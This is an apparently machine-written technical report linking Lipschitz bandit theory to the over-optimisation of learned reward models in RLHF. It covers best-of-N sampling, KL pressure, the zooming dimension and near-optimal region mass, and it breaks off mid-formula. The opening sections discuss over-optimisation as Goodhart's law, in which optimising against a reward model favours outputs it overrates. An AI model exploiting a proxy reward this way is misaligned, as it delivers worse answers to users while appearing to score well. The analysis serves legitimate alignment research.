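# Near-optimal regions in Lipschitz bandits and the over-optimisation of learned reward models

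## Near-optimal regions, learned rewards and the question of how far to search

Lipschitz bandit theory is a branch of machine learning about finding the highest point of an unknown function that cannot change too abruptly, measuring one point at a time and using as few measurements as possible. Developers of language models cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers. They then search for answers that score well, both in training and when the language model is in use. Reward-model over-optimisation occurs when this search goes so far that the answers get worse even though their scores keep rising.

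Lipschitz bandits and the over-optimisation of learned reward models both involve a search for a maximum. Bandit theory describes precisely how the number of samples such a search needs depends on how much of the space is nearly as good as the best point. Whether this helps with language models is an open question, and stating it properly requires some definitions from both subjects.

### Learning a score from comparisons

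An output's true reward is the quality we want from it, which nobody can compute for most writing tasks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this in three steps, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The first is to train a language model that can follow a user's request. The second is to collect preference data and fit a reward model to them. The third is to optimise the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for answers that a program can check.

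Each item of preference data is a pair of answers to the same prompt, in which an annotator has marked the better one. The annotator may be a person or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, a carefully prompted language model. The reward model is usually also a language model that outputs a single number, the proxy reward, at the last token of the answer.

Training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the annotator prefers A with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). A tie gives 50%, a one-point lead 73% and a two-point lead 88%. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. This is 0.31 if the model scored the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point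 lower. Training adjusts the network to make the total penalty small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every penalty unchanged, so the raw score does not measure absolute quality. What the reward model learns also depends on which pairs it is trained on. If every rejected answer was obviously bad, it may learn coarse preferences about format and little about subtle differences in truthfulness.

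There are two common ways to use the finished score. Both start from the reference policy, which is the language model before optimisation, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. Best-of-N draws N outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to raise the average proxy reward and, in the usual version, subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, scaled by a coefficient β. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the ideal solution to this penalised problem, which multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is its proxy reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. When β is small, most of the probability goes to the outputs with the highest proxy reward.

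Either method can over-optimise the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The reward model is an imperfect proxy, so selecting hard on its score favours outputs it overrates as well as good ones. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on. A true reward that merely stalls is a milder problem. According to *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), best-of-N "searches for its maximum" rather than sampling the reward model. The damage from best-of-N therefore comes from the number of draws alone, and drawing fewer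 candidates undoes it.

### Two sizes for one region

The word "bandit" comes from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines (arms) with unknown average payouts and has to learn which is best while playing. In the Lipschitz version the arms form a continuum. *X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues, 2010) gives the price of a new product, the transmission power of a radio and the temperature of a chemical reaction as examples. The learner picks a point x, sees a noisy reading of its reward f(x), and picks again.

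The shortfall of a point is the highest attainable reward minus the reward at that point. The near-optimal region at tolerance ε is the set of points whose shortfall is at most ε. One measure of its size is its mass, the probability that a random draw from some fixed distribution lands in it. Another is its packing number, the largest number of points that fit inside it if every two must lie more than a given distance apart. This is roughly the number of distinct places in the region.

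These are easy to confuse, but two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show how they differ. The first, the peak, is a tent with its top at 0.5 that falls at slope 1 on both sides. The second, the plateau, is flat at its maximum from 0.4 to 0.6 and falls at slope 1 outside that range. We draw points uniformly and use ε as the spacing for the packing number.

| Tolerance ε | Peak: mass | Peak: packing number | Plateau: mass | Plateau: packing number |
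|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.22 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.202 | 202 |

The peak's region is an interval of length 2ε. It can hold a point at each end, but any third point would be within ε of one of them. The packing number therefore stays at 2 as ε shrinks, while the region's mass goes to zero. On the plateau, a random draw always has at least a one-in-five chance of success, and the packing number grows without limit as ε shrinks.

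A plateau of exact maximisers does not hurt a bandit learner, even though it gives the learner more places to tell apart. Potfer and Perchet (2026), in *Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit*, prove a better bound on the learner's total loss when the set of exact maximisers is extended, since time spent on the plateau adds no loss. The learner loses reward at points that are nearly but not quite optimal. The zooming dimension, the exponent in the standard bandit bounds, measures how fast the number of small balls needed to cover these points grows as ε shrinks.

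For mass, the corresponding exponent is the growth exponent b, defined so that the region's mass behaves like a constant times ε to the power b. The peak has mass 2ε, so b = 1, and the plateau has b = 0. A small b means a large region. Bubeck and colleagues credit Auer and others with the earlier observation that a learner's losses should depend on how fast the volume of the near-optimal region shrinks, which is the idea that b expresses.

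The exponent b grows quickly with dimension. Bubeck and colleagues consider peaks in D dimensions where the reward falls off as the distance from the top to the power a. The near-optimal region is then a ball of radius ε^(1/a), with volume proportional to ε^(D/a), so b = D/a under a uniform distribution. In ten dimensions, a cone (a = 1) has b = 10 and a parabolic peak (a = 2) has b = 5. The cone has the larger b but the smaller packing number, which is roughly the volume divided by ε^D. As ε shrinks, the packing number stays constant for the cone and grows like 1/ε^5 for the parabola.

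If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate and the cone's top is at the centre of the unit cube, the region at ε = 0.01 has a mass of about 10^−17. Its packing number is 1,024 at this and every smaller ε. Blind sampling would need about 10^17 draws on average to hit the region, while a learner that uses each measurement to choose the next would need far fewer.

Such a learner needs some guarantee that nearby points have similar rewards. Bubeck and colleagues point out that with infinitely many arms and no assumption about the rewards, no strategy does well on every problem. Under the Lipschitz condition, two outputs at distance t differ in reward by at most L times t, for some constant L. Every point within ε/L of the best one is therefore in the near-optimal region, so the region cannot be arbitrarily small.

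A Lipschitz bound with a very large L helps little more than having no bound at all. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses a reward that equals 1/2 everywhere except on one bump, where it rises at slope L to a slightly higher value. If the bump is 0.1 high and L is 1, the bump covers a fifth of the interval. If L is 100, it covers 0.002 of the interval, and a reading taken anywhere else doesn't show where it is.

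Mass suits language models much better than the packing number as a measure of a region's size, because it needs only a distribution over outputs, which the reference policy provides. The packing number and L both need a distance between outputs, and there is no obvious way to define one between two essays.

### Pressure, measured in nats

Optimisation pressure is how far selection has moved the output distribution away from the reference policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over outputs drawn from the new distribution. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same.

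For best-of-N there is a formula. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score below it. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The winner among N draws has a rank with density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1; Gui and colleagues note that at N = 64 about half of the winners already come from the top percentile. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

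KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

This comes to 1.40 nats at N = 10, 3.62 at N = 100 and 8.01 at N = 8,192, the largest N that Aouad and colleagues tried. Once N is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, so increasing the pressure takes few extra draws at first and very many later.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which papers had quoted as exact for years, is an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the N draws. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the better output almost every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the value given by the formula grows without bound.

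That ceiling is an instance of a general rule linking pressure to near-optimal regions. Take a region of mass m and condition on it, which means keeping only the outputs inside and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Each remaining output becomes 1/m times as likely as before, so the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is log(1/m) for every output. The average is therefore also log(1/m), and conditioning on the region requires log(1/m) nats of pressure. No other distribution confined to the region requires less. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a database paper about scanned text, gives a short proof. In the two-output example m is 1/2, which gives the ceiling of log 2.

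If the near-optimal region has mass Cε^b, confining the output to it requires a KL divergence of b·log(1/ε) − log C nats, so each tenfold reduction in the tolerance ε adds 2.3b nats. The one-dimensional peak requires 1.61 nats for ε = 0.1, 3.91 for 0.01 and 6.21 for 0.001. The plateau never requires more than 1.61 nats. The ten-dimensional cone requires 39 nats at ε = 0.01, and best-of-N would need more than 10^17 draws to reach that divergence.

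These figures are lower bounds, because a policy can move a long way from the reference without getting any closer to high reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they therefore warn against using KL to compare different methods. KL is still a reasonable measure within a single method.

### What the bandit results were written for

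None of these bandit papers is about reward models. Potfer and Perchet list auctions, dynamic pricing and the tuning of other algorithms' settings as applications. In those problems, the learner directly measures the quantity it is trying to optimise. The measurements have random noise that averages out to zero, so taking more of them reduces the error. But a reward model makes the same mistake each time it scores the same answer, so repeated scoring doesn't help. Selection then pushes outputs into the near-optimal region of the proxy reward, and the definitions above don't guarantee that this region overlaps with the near-optimal region of the true reward.

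Direct measurements of the zooming dimension also seem to be missing. Two arXiv searches for "zooming dimension" found no paper that measures it on a language model's reward, but they did not cover the related term "near-optimality dimension" or anything outside arXiv. In the bandit setting, the learner does not know the zooming dimension because, as *Quantum Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) observes, it depends on the unknown reward function. Anyone with a proxy reward model, however, can query it as often as they like, so an estimate looks feasible once a distance between texts is chosen.

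The following three questions require different kinds of evidence. How far must one search to get near the maximum of a function? Does the answer still hold when the score is learned and sometimes wrong? Is a neural reward model smooth enough for a theory that assumes the Lipschitz condition to apply?

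## Proofs for Lipschitz bandits and the zooming dimension

Bandit theory measures a search by the reward the learner loses during it. In each of T rounds, the learner picks a point and receives a noisy reward between 0 and 1. The average loss from picking a point is its shortfall, and the regret R(T) is the expected sum of the shortfalls over all T rounds. If R(T) grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round, R(T)/T, falls towards zero. The theorems below are about how fast it falls.

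Best-of-N does not accumulate losses in this way, since a discarded draft wastes only computing time. Regret bounds still apply to a single final choice, because a point picked at random from the T rounds has an expected shortfall of R(T)/T.

### The cost of a fixed grid

The simplest strategy tries only the points of a grid laid over the space. With d coordinates and a spacing of δ, the grid has about δ^(−d) points. Telling two points apart when their rewards differ by δ takes about 1/δ² readings, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Checking the whole grid therefore takes about δ^(−(d+2)) rounds, and under the Lipschitz condition the best grid point falls short of the true maximum by at most a constant times δ. With T rounds, the best achievable spacing is T^(−1/(d+2)), and the regret is about T^((d+1)/(d+2)). In two dimensions, a hundred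 million rounds allow a spacing of 0.01, with 10,000 grid points and a regret of roughly a million.

No algorithm has a better exponent on every Lipschitz function. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2013), in *Bandits and experts in metric spaces*, called it "strikingly odd" that such a simple method should be optimal, since it never refines the grid where rewards turn out to be high. They traced this to the proof of the lower bound, which uses a contrived reward function that is flat at some distance scales and very steep at much smaller ones, so a reading at one point gives almost no information about its neighbours. An algorithm may do better on gentler functions.

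### The zooming algorithm

The zooming algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues starts with a coarse set of test points and adds more only where rewards look high. We rescale distances so that L = 1 and no two points are more than 1 apart. The algorithm runs in phases, each twice as long as the last, and starts afresh in each phase. It uses a confidence radius and two rules to manage a finite list of active points.

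The confidence radius measures how uncertain a point's average reward still is. In phase i, which lasts 2^i rounds, a point played n times so far has a radius of √(8i/(1+n)). In phase 20, which lasts about a million rounds, the radius shrinks to 1 after 159 plays and to 0.1 after 15,999. Because L = 1, the learner cannot yet distinguish an active point from the others within this radius of it, which make up its confidence ball.

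The covering rule requires every point in the space to lie in the confidence ball of some active point. Whenever a point does not, the algorithm makes it active. The first active point's ball initially contains the whole space. As the algorithm plays that point more often, the ball shrinks and leaves parts of the space uncovered, so the algorithm activates new points to cover them.

The selection rule is to play the active point with the highest index, where the index is the point's average reward plus twice its confidence radius. One radius allows for noise in the average, and the other allows for a better neighbour in the ball.

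The algorithm plays often where rewards are high, so the balls there shrink and the active points lie closer together. In a low-reward region, a few plays are enough to show that even the most optimistic estimate of the reward is below what other regions offer, so the ball there stays wide.

### From plays to regret

The regret bound follows from the fact that an active point's shortfall is at most three times its confidence radius. This holds as long as every average is within its confidence radius of the true mean, which happens in phase i with probability at least 1 − 4^(−i).

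To see why, suppose the algorithm is about to play x, whose radius is r(x). By the covering rule, the best point in the space lies in the ball of some active point y, of radius r(y), so f(y) is at most r(y) below the maximum of f. The average reward at y is at least f(y) − r(y), so the index of y is at least f(y) + r(y), which is at least the maximum. The algorithm chose x over y, so the index of x is also at least the maximum. But the index of x is at most f(x) + 3r(x), so the shortfall of x is at most 3r(x).

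Substituting the formula for the radius into the inequality shows that, in phase i, the algorithm plays a point with shortfall Δ at most 72i/Δ² times. In phase 20, a point with a shortfall of 0.5 gets at most 5,760 of the million plays, and a point with a shortfall of 0.1 gets at most 144,000.

It also keeps bad points apart. A new point becomes active only outside the existing balls, and the ball around a point with shortfall Δ always has a radius of at least Δ/3. Any two active points with shortfalls between r/2 and r are therefore more than r/6 apart, so a set of diameter less than r/8 contains at most one of them. Kleinberg and colleagues define the zooming dimension d_z as the smallest exponent for which C·r^(−d_z) such sets cover all the points with shortfalls in this range at every scale r, for some fixed constant C. At most C·r^(−d_z) of those points can therefore be active.

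Each of these points gets about (log T)/r² plays and loses at most r per play. The ring's total cost is therefore about

C·r^(−d_z) × (log T)/r² × r = C·log T·r^(−(d_z+1)).

Halving r at least doubles this cost, so the finest ring dominates the sum over all rings. We stop the sum at some smallest scale ρ. Points with a shortfall below ρ cost at most ρ per round, or ρT in total. The two costs balance when ρT is about ρ^(−(d_z+1)), which gives ρ = T^(−1/(d_z+2)) and, apart from C and logarithms,

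R(T) ≈ T^((d_z+1)/(d_z+2)).

Reaching an average shortfall of ε therefore takes about ε^(−(d_z+2)) trials, because there are roughly ε^(−d_z) places to tell apart and each needs about ε^(−2) readings. This bound has the same form as the grid bound, with d_z in place of d, and the algorithm achieves it without knowing d_z.

### Peaks of different shapes

The reward f(x) = 1 − |x|^a in d dimensions shows what the zooming dimension responds to. Its near-optimal region is the ball of radius ε^(1/a) described earlier, with b = d/a. Covering that ball with balls of radius ε takes about (ε^(1/a)/ε)^d of them, so d_z = d(1 − 1/a), which equals d − b. In two dimensions, leaving out constants and logarithms:

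| Shape of the peak | Growth exponent b | Zooming dimension | Regret bound | Trials for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone (a = 1) | 2 | 0 | T^(1/2) | 10^4 |
| Quadratic (a = 2) | 1 | 1 | T^(2/3) | 10^6 |
| Flatter (a = 4) | 0.5 | 1.5 | T^(5/7) | 10^7 |
| Worst case (a → ∞) | 0 | 2 | T^(3/4) | 10^8 |

A sharp peak is easy for an adaptive learner to find because rewards fall off quickly in every direction, so a few samples can rule out most of the space. On a flat peak, the learner has to distinguish many points whose rewards differ very little.

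The constant C can undo much of this advantage. A single cone-shaped peak has a zooming dimension of 0 in any number of dimensions, but the value of C that Kleinberg and colleagues derive for it is 64 to the power of the doubling dimension, a measure of the space that is at most d for d coordinates. With ten coordinates, C can be as large as about 10^18. Their estimate is larger than necessary, but even a careful count grows exponentially with d.

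### What the lower bounds establish

The exponent (d_z+1)/(d_z+2) is the best possible as a function of d_z. For a given zooming dimension, some reward functions are as hard as the upper bound allows, though others may be easier. A lower bound can only apply to a class of functions, because for any single function, the trivial algorithm that always plays its maximiser has no regret.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a dichotomy in the regret that an algorithm can guarantee for every function on a given space. If the space is compact and has only countably many points, an algorithm can keep its regret within any rate that grows faster than log T. On an uncountable space such as an interval, no algorithm can guarantee a rate below √T. Texts up to a fixed length form a finite set, for which regret of order log T is possible, but the constant in front grows with the number of arms, and there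 are so many possible essays that the guarantee is useless in practice. The exponents are informative about such a set only over the range of ε where it behaves like a continuous space.

### HOO and the choice of distance

Bubeck, Stoltz and colleagues (2008) proved a similar bound by a different method in *Online Optimization in X-Armed Bandits*. Their algorithm, HOO (hierarchical optimistic optimisation), divides the space into a tree of nested cells. It gives each cell an optimistic estimate, which is the average reward inside the cell plus allowances for noise and the cell's size. A parent's estimate cannot exceed the highest of its children's. In each round HOO follows the highest estimates down the tree to a leaf, plays a point there and splits the leaf.

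HOO needs a weaker condition than the Lipschitz condition. Bubeck and colleagues assume that if x has shortfall s, any other point y has shortfall at most s plus the larger of s and the dissimilarity between x and y. At a maximiser, where s = 0, this is the usual Lipschitz bound. Away from the maximisers it allows more variation, so two points can have shortfalls of 0.25 and 0.5 however close together they are. The reward can therefore jump between nearby bad options, but any jumps near a maximiser must be small. A similar relaxation works for the zooming algorithm, because Kleinberg and colleagues' proof uses the Lipschitz bound only for pairs that include an optimal point.

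HOO's regret bound uses the near-optimality dimension in place of d_z. *A Parallel algorithm for X-Armed bandits* (2015) defines a version of it as the smallest exponent d for which fewer than C·ε^(−d) disjoint balls, with radii proportional to ε, can have their centres in the near-optimal region. This definition covers the whole region, whereas the zooming dimension covers only a ring of it. The two exponents are equal for the peaks in the table but differ when the reward has an exact plateau, because the rings leave the plateau out.

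The exponent depends on the choice of dissimilarity, which need not be ordinary distance. If we use squared distance for the quadratic peak in two dimensions, a ball of size ε has an ordinary radius of √ε, which is also the radius of the near-optimal region. A constant number of balls therefore covers the region at every ε, so the near-optimality dimension falls from 1 to 0 and the regret bound improves from T^(2/3) to √T. Bubeck and colleagues use this approach to obtain regret of about √T in any dimension when the reward has finitely many maxima and the learner knows how the reward falls off around them.

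The exponent therefore depends on both the reward and the distance, so a carefully chosen way of comparing texts could make the same reward model look much easier to search. The comparison does not have to be a true distance, because Kleinberg and colleagues' proof never uses the triangle inequality, which squared distance violates. Later algorithms also require the learner to know less in advance. *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026) lists two parameter-free successors to HOO, SOO and StoSOO, and later work on learners that do not know the Lipschitz constant.

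### Rates from volume

Another result uses the growth exponent b directly. Wang, Balakrishnan and Singh (2018), in *Optimization of Smooth Functions with Noisy Observations*, studied a learner that makes n noisy queries and then names one point. Their results are about minimisation, which is the same problem upside down. If the near-optimal region has volume of order ε^b, the shortfall of the named point is about

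n^(−α/(2α+d−αb)),

where α is the smoothness of the function. A value of 1 corresponds to the Lipschitz condition and a value of 2 to functions with bounded second derivatives. For α = 1, reaching shortfall ε takes about ε^(−(d+2−b)) queries. Since d_z = d − b for the family of peaks above, this agrees with the zooming bound.

Their algorithm divides the queries into about log n batches. It spreads the first batch over the whole space, fits local polynomials to the readings, and discards every location whose best plausible value is worse than the worst plausible value of some other location. It then spreads the next batch over only the remaining locations. The proof requires near-optimal regions of reasonably regular shape, because a region made of many tiny, scattered pieces could have almost no volume and still take many queries to explore.

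Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that is more local than the worst case. The learner knows a reference function exactly, but the true function is an unknown variant whose values differ from the reference by at most about the learner's target shortfall. Even with this knowledge, no algorithm beats the rate above on all the variants, apart from logarithmic factors. The constant function is the hardest reference, because a slight bump anywhere would move the maximum.

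Their comparison with a passive learner, which queries points drawn uniformly at random, matters most for the analogy with language models. The passive learner's rate is n^(−α/(2α+d)) whatever the value of b. For a quadratic peak in ten dimensions, the adaptive rate is n^(−1/2) and the passive rate is n^(−1/7). Again ignoring constants, reducing the shortfall to 0.1 then takes on the order of 100 adaptive queries or 10 million passive ones.

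Best-of-N is also passive, because no draft depends on the scores of earlier ones. The theorem does not cover best-of-N directly, because the drafts come from the reference policy and the reward model scores them without noise. But the contrast shows that the bandit exponent cannot simply be transferred to best-of-N. In Wang and colleagues' formula, a larger b makes the search easier for an adaptive learner, but it raises the pressure needed to confine outputs to the near-optimal region by selection alone.

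### Finding a maximum and certifying it

Since a reward model's scores carry no random noise, theory without noise fits a search over proxy reward better. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, consider a learner that reads exact values and must also certify its answer. Besides recommending a point, it gives an upper limit on that point's shortfall, and the limit must be correct for every function with Lipschitz constant L. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of evaluations needed to certify a shortfall of ε is

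∫ dx / (shortfall(x) + ε)^d.

The formula gives more weight to locations with higher rewards. Near the maximum, the learner has to examine points about ε/L apart. For a location with a shortfall of 0.5, one reading within about 0.5/L is enough, because the reward cannot climb to the maximum over a shorter distance. On the unit interval with ε = 0.001, the integral is about 12 for the peak from the previous section and about 212 for the plateau. For a constant function it is 1,000.

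The algorithm that achieves this is a certified version of an older method named DOO. Like HOO, it works on nested cells. It repeatedly splits the cell with the highest upper bound on the function, where a cell's bound is the value at its centre plus L times its greatest width. The certificate is the difference between the highest bound and the best value seen so far. The running time for n evaluations is of order n log n.

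For the lower bound, Bachoc and colleagues show that too few evaluations leave gaps in the near-optimal region. Adding a bump or a dip to the function in one of these gaps would not change any observed value. The algorithm would therefore make the same recommendation for the original function and the altered versions, and for at least one of them the recommendation would fall short of the maximum by more than ε. The argument requires the learner's assumed L to be larger than the function's true steepest slope, because a bump adds slope. If the learner knows the steepest slope exactly, two evaluations are enough for some functions in two or more dimensions.

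Finding a good point can take far fewer evaluations than certifying that it is good. On a constant function, the first guess is already optimal, but certifying that it is within ε of optimal takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations. Best-of-N does not try to certify its choice, so we don't learn how much higher an unseen draft would have scored. Even a certificate for the proxy reward would not bound the shortfall in true reward.

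For peaks with a > 1, the integral grows like ε^(−d_z), while the number of trials in the noisy bandit problem grows like ε^(−(d_z+2)). The extra factor of ε^(−2) comes from averaging out noise. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the number of trials falls to about ε^(−(d_z+1)) if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best point's mean reward is exactly 1, because rewards near the top then hardly vary. For the quadratic peak in two dimensions with ε = 0.01, these formulas give about 100 evaluations without noise, 10^4 when the best mean reward is 1, and 10^6 in general.

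### Plateaus and the finer bound

The zooming dimension describes only how the rings behave as ε goes to zero, and it leaves out the set of exact maximisers. Potfer and Perchet proved a bound in 2026 that takes account of the whole reward function over a finite number of rounds. Their algorithm is PACO (Phased Adaptive Covering Optimization). In phase k it sets a resolution of 2^(−k) and proceeds as follows:

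1. Cover the active region, which is the whole space at first, with test points about 2^(−k)/L apart.
2. Play each remaining test point once per pass. After each pass, drop any point whose upper confidence limit is more than 2^(−k) below the highest lower limit.
3. Stop when the confidence radius is at most a quarter of 2^(−k). The new active region consists of the balls of radius 2^(−k)/L around the surviving points.

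With high probability the exact maximisers always stay in the active region, and after phase k every point in it has a shortfall of at most 4·2^(−k). The regret is then at most

C·log T · ∫ dx / max(shortfall(x), 2^(−K))^(d+1),

where the integral leaves out the exact maximisers and K is the phase that the algorithm has reached by round T. The power d+1 comes from the same multiplication as before. At shortfall Δ there are about Δ^(−d) test points per unit of volume, each gets about Δ^(−2) plays, and each play costs Δ. The integral stops growing below 2^(−K) because T rounds are too few to resolve finer differences.

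Exact maximisers help because they use up rounds without adding regret. Suppose that they form a set of dimension d*. In phase k that set holds about 2^(k·d*) test points, and each gets about 2^(2k) plays, so the phase lasts for about 2^(k(d*+2)) rounds. The learner therefore reaches only a modest value of k by round T, while the losses come from the rings and amount to about 2^(k(d_z+1)). Combining the two gives a regret of about

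T^((d_z+1)/(max(d_z, d*)+2)).

This improves on the zooming bound whenever d* is greater than d_z.

Suppose the reward is highest on a flat disc in two dimensions and falls at a constant slope outside it. The disc has d* = 2. About 1/r small balls cover a thin ring around the disc, so d_z = 1. The near-optimality dimension also includes the disc, so it equals 2. The regret bound is T^(3/4) with the near-optimality dimension, T^(2/3) with the zooming dimension and T^(1/2) for PACO. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are about 1,000,000, 215,000 and 10,000 after a hundred million rounds. Part of the difference may come from the proofs rather than the algorithms, because Potfer and Perchet's analysis does not carry over directly to the zooming algorithm, and they leave open whether the same bound holds for it.

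The gain is limited when the set of maximisers is connected and does not touch the edge of the space, because d* is then at most d_z + 1, much as a solid has one more dimension than its surface. For the plateau on the unit interval, d_z = 0 and d* = 1, and the regret is about T^(1/3). This doesn't contradict the √T barrier on an interval, which limits what an algorithm can guarantee on every function at once.

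Potfer and Perchet's lower bound covers only the part of the integral over points whose shortfall is greater than about T^(−1/(d+2)). It applies to algorithms that achieve the worst-case rate on every L-Lipschitz function, which excludes an algorithm that merely guesses one maximiser. For the flat disc, the lower bound is T^(1/2), which matches PACO's upper bound up to logarithms. There is still a gap for the sharper peaks. For the quadratic peak in two dimensions, the lower bound is T^(1/2) and the upper bound is T^(2/3). For the cone, they are T^(1/4) and T^(1/2).

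Potfer and Perchet also relax the Lipschitz condition so that it limits only how fast the reward rises as every coordinate increases or stays the same. The reward can still drop suddenly in that direction. In pricing, for example, if a buyer will pay up to 0.6, revenue rises with the price until 0.6 and then falls to zero. A reading at one price now limits the revenue only at slightly higher prices, so the algorithm covers the space with boxes that extend forward from each test point. The maximisers still stay in the active region, and the limit on plays per test point still holds. But the active region can now contain very bad points, such as a price just above 0.6, because nothing limits how far the reward drops between test points. The regret bound in terms of packing numbers holds with different constants, and the integral version holds under an extra assumption about the shape of the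 space behind each near-optimal point.

Sudden drops can make the problem easier. If the value at every point that is not a maximiser is below the maximum by at least some fixed gap, a fine enough set of boxes must have a maximiser among its test points. The problem then reduces to choosing among finitely many arms, and regret grows only like log T. An ordinary Lipschitz function on a connected space cannot have such a gap unless it is constant. However, the extension requires coordinates with a forward direction, which prices and bids have but texts lack.

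## Proofs for search by random sampling

Best-of-N never uses the distance between two outputs, so its success depends only on how much probability the reference policy assigns to outputs whose reward is close to the maximum. The theory of search by random sampling is simpler than that of Lipschitz bandits, and its central quantity is the growth exponent b rather than the zooming dimension.

### Draws and shortfall

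Suppose the near-optimal region at tolerance ε has mass m. N random draws all miss it with probability (1 − m)^N, or roughly exp(−Nm). The first hit takes 1/m draws on average, and 3/m draws give a 95% chance of at least one hit. If m = ε^b, the search therefore takes about ε^(−b) draws. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of draws by 2^b, which is 4 for b = 2 and about 10^15 for b = 50.

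We can also fix N and ask how good the winner is. Scale the rewards so that shortfalls lie between 0 and 1, and let a single draw have a shortfall of at most u with probability u^b. The best of N draws has a shortfall above u with probability (1 − u^b)^N. Integrating this over u gives the expected shortfall, which for large N is about

Γ(1 + 1/b) · N^(−1/b).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Here its value is between 0.88 and 1 whenever b is at least 1, so it is a minor correction.

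| Growth exponent b | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 8,192 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

For b = 50, more than eight thousand draws barely improve on one. The value of b in the middle row is plausible for language models. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) fits the same power law to reward-model scores, with 1/κ in place of b, and uses a typical κ of 0.1, or b = 10, for one set of prompts.

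The shortfall declines exponentially with optimisation pressure, measured by KL divergence. For large N, the KL divergence K of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, so N^(−1/b) shrinks like exp(−K/b). Each extra nat reduces the remaining shortfall by 39% if b = 2, about 10% if b = 10, and 2% if b = 50.

The winner's rank among the reference policy's outputs does not depend on b, so b matters only when we convert a rank into a reward. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (Aziz, Anderton and colleagues, 2018) separates these two steps. Its learner looks for an option in the top fraction α, however the rewards are distributed. If the power law holds, such an option has a shortfall of at most a constant times α^(1/b). With a constant of 1, an output in the top 1% has a shortfall of at most 0.1 for b = 2 and at most 0.91 for b = 50.

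### Infinitely many arms

Bandit theorists call this kind of search the infinitely-many-armed bandit, which Berry and colleagues formalised in 1997. At each step, the learner either draws a new arm at random from a fixed distribution, called the reservoir, or takes another noisy reading of an arm it already has. The arms have no positions, so a reading of one arm gives no information about any other.

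The standard assumption is that the mass of arms within ε of the best lies between two constant multiples of ε^β, so β is the same as the growth exponent b. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) still makes this assumption for arms whose rewards change over time. Aziz, Anderton and colleagues give an example that resembles the text problem. Someone choosing among a huge number of classifiers can test any of them, but it is unclear whether the error rate varies smoothly with a classifier's parameters.

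When measurements are noisy, the learner must choose between trying more arms and measuring fewer arms accurately. Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam (2018), in *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs*, illustrate this with votes on 3,795 captions from the *New Yorker* cartoon contest. A standard algorithm found a fairly funny caption sooner when they ran it on a small random subset, but such a subset seldom contained a caption close to the best one.

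Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, found the best compromise for a learner that takes n readings and then picks one arm. Up to logarithmic factors, the shortfall of that arm is about n^(−1/2) if b is below 2 and n^(−1/b) if b is above 2. They proved that no algorithm can improve on these rates for every reservoir with a given b. The second rate is also the rate without noise, so noise has little effect when b is large.

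A count of the readings explains this. Out of M arms, about M·s^b have a shortfall near s, and the learner needs about 1/s² readings to reject each one, so rejecting them all takes about M·s^(b−2) readings. When b is above 2, this total is largest for s near 1, so most of the readings go to bad arms that need only a few each. When b is below 2, the few arms near the top take most of the readings. The algorithm then draws only about n^(b/2) arms. The best of them has a shortfall of about n^(−1/2), which is also the limit on how accurately n readings of a single arm could measure its reward.

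Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam extended the count to reservoirs of any shape. Up to logarithms, finding an arm with a shortfall of at most ε takes about

1/ε² + (1/m) · ∫ (1/s²)

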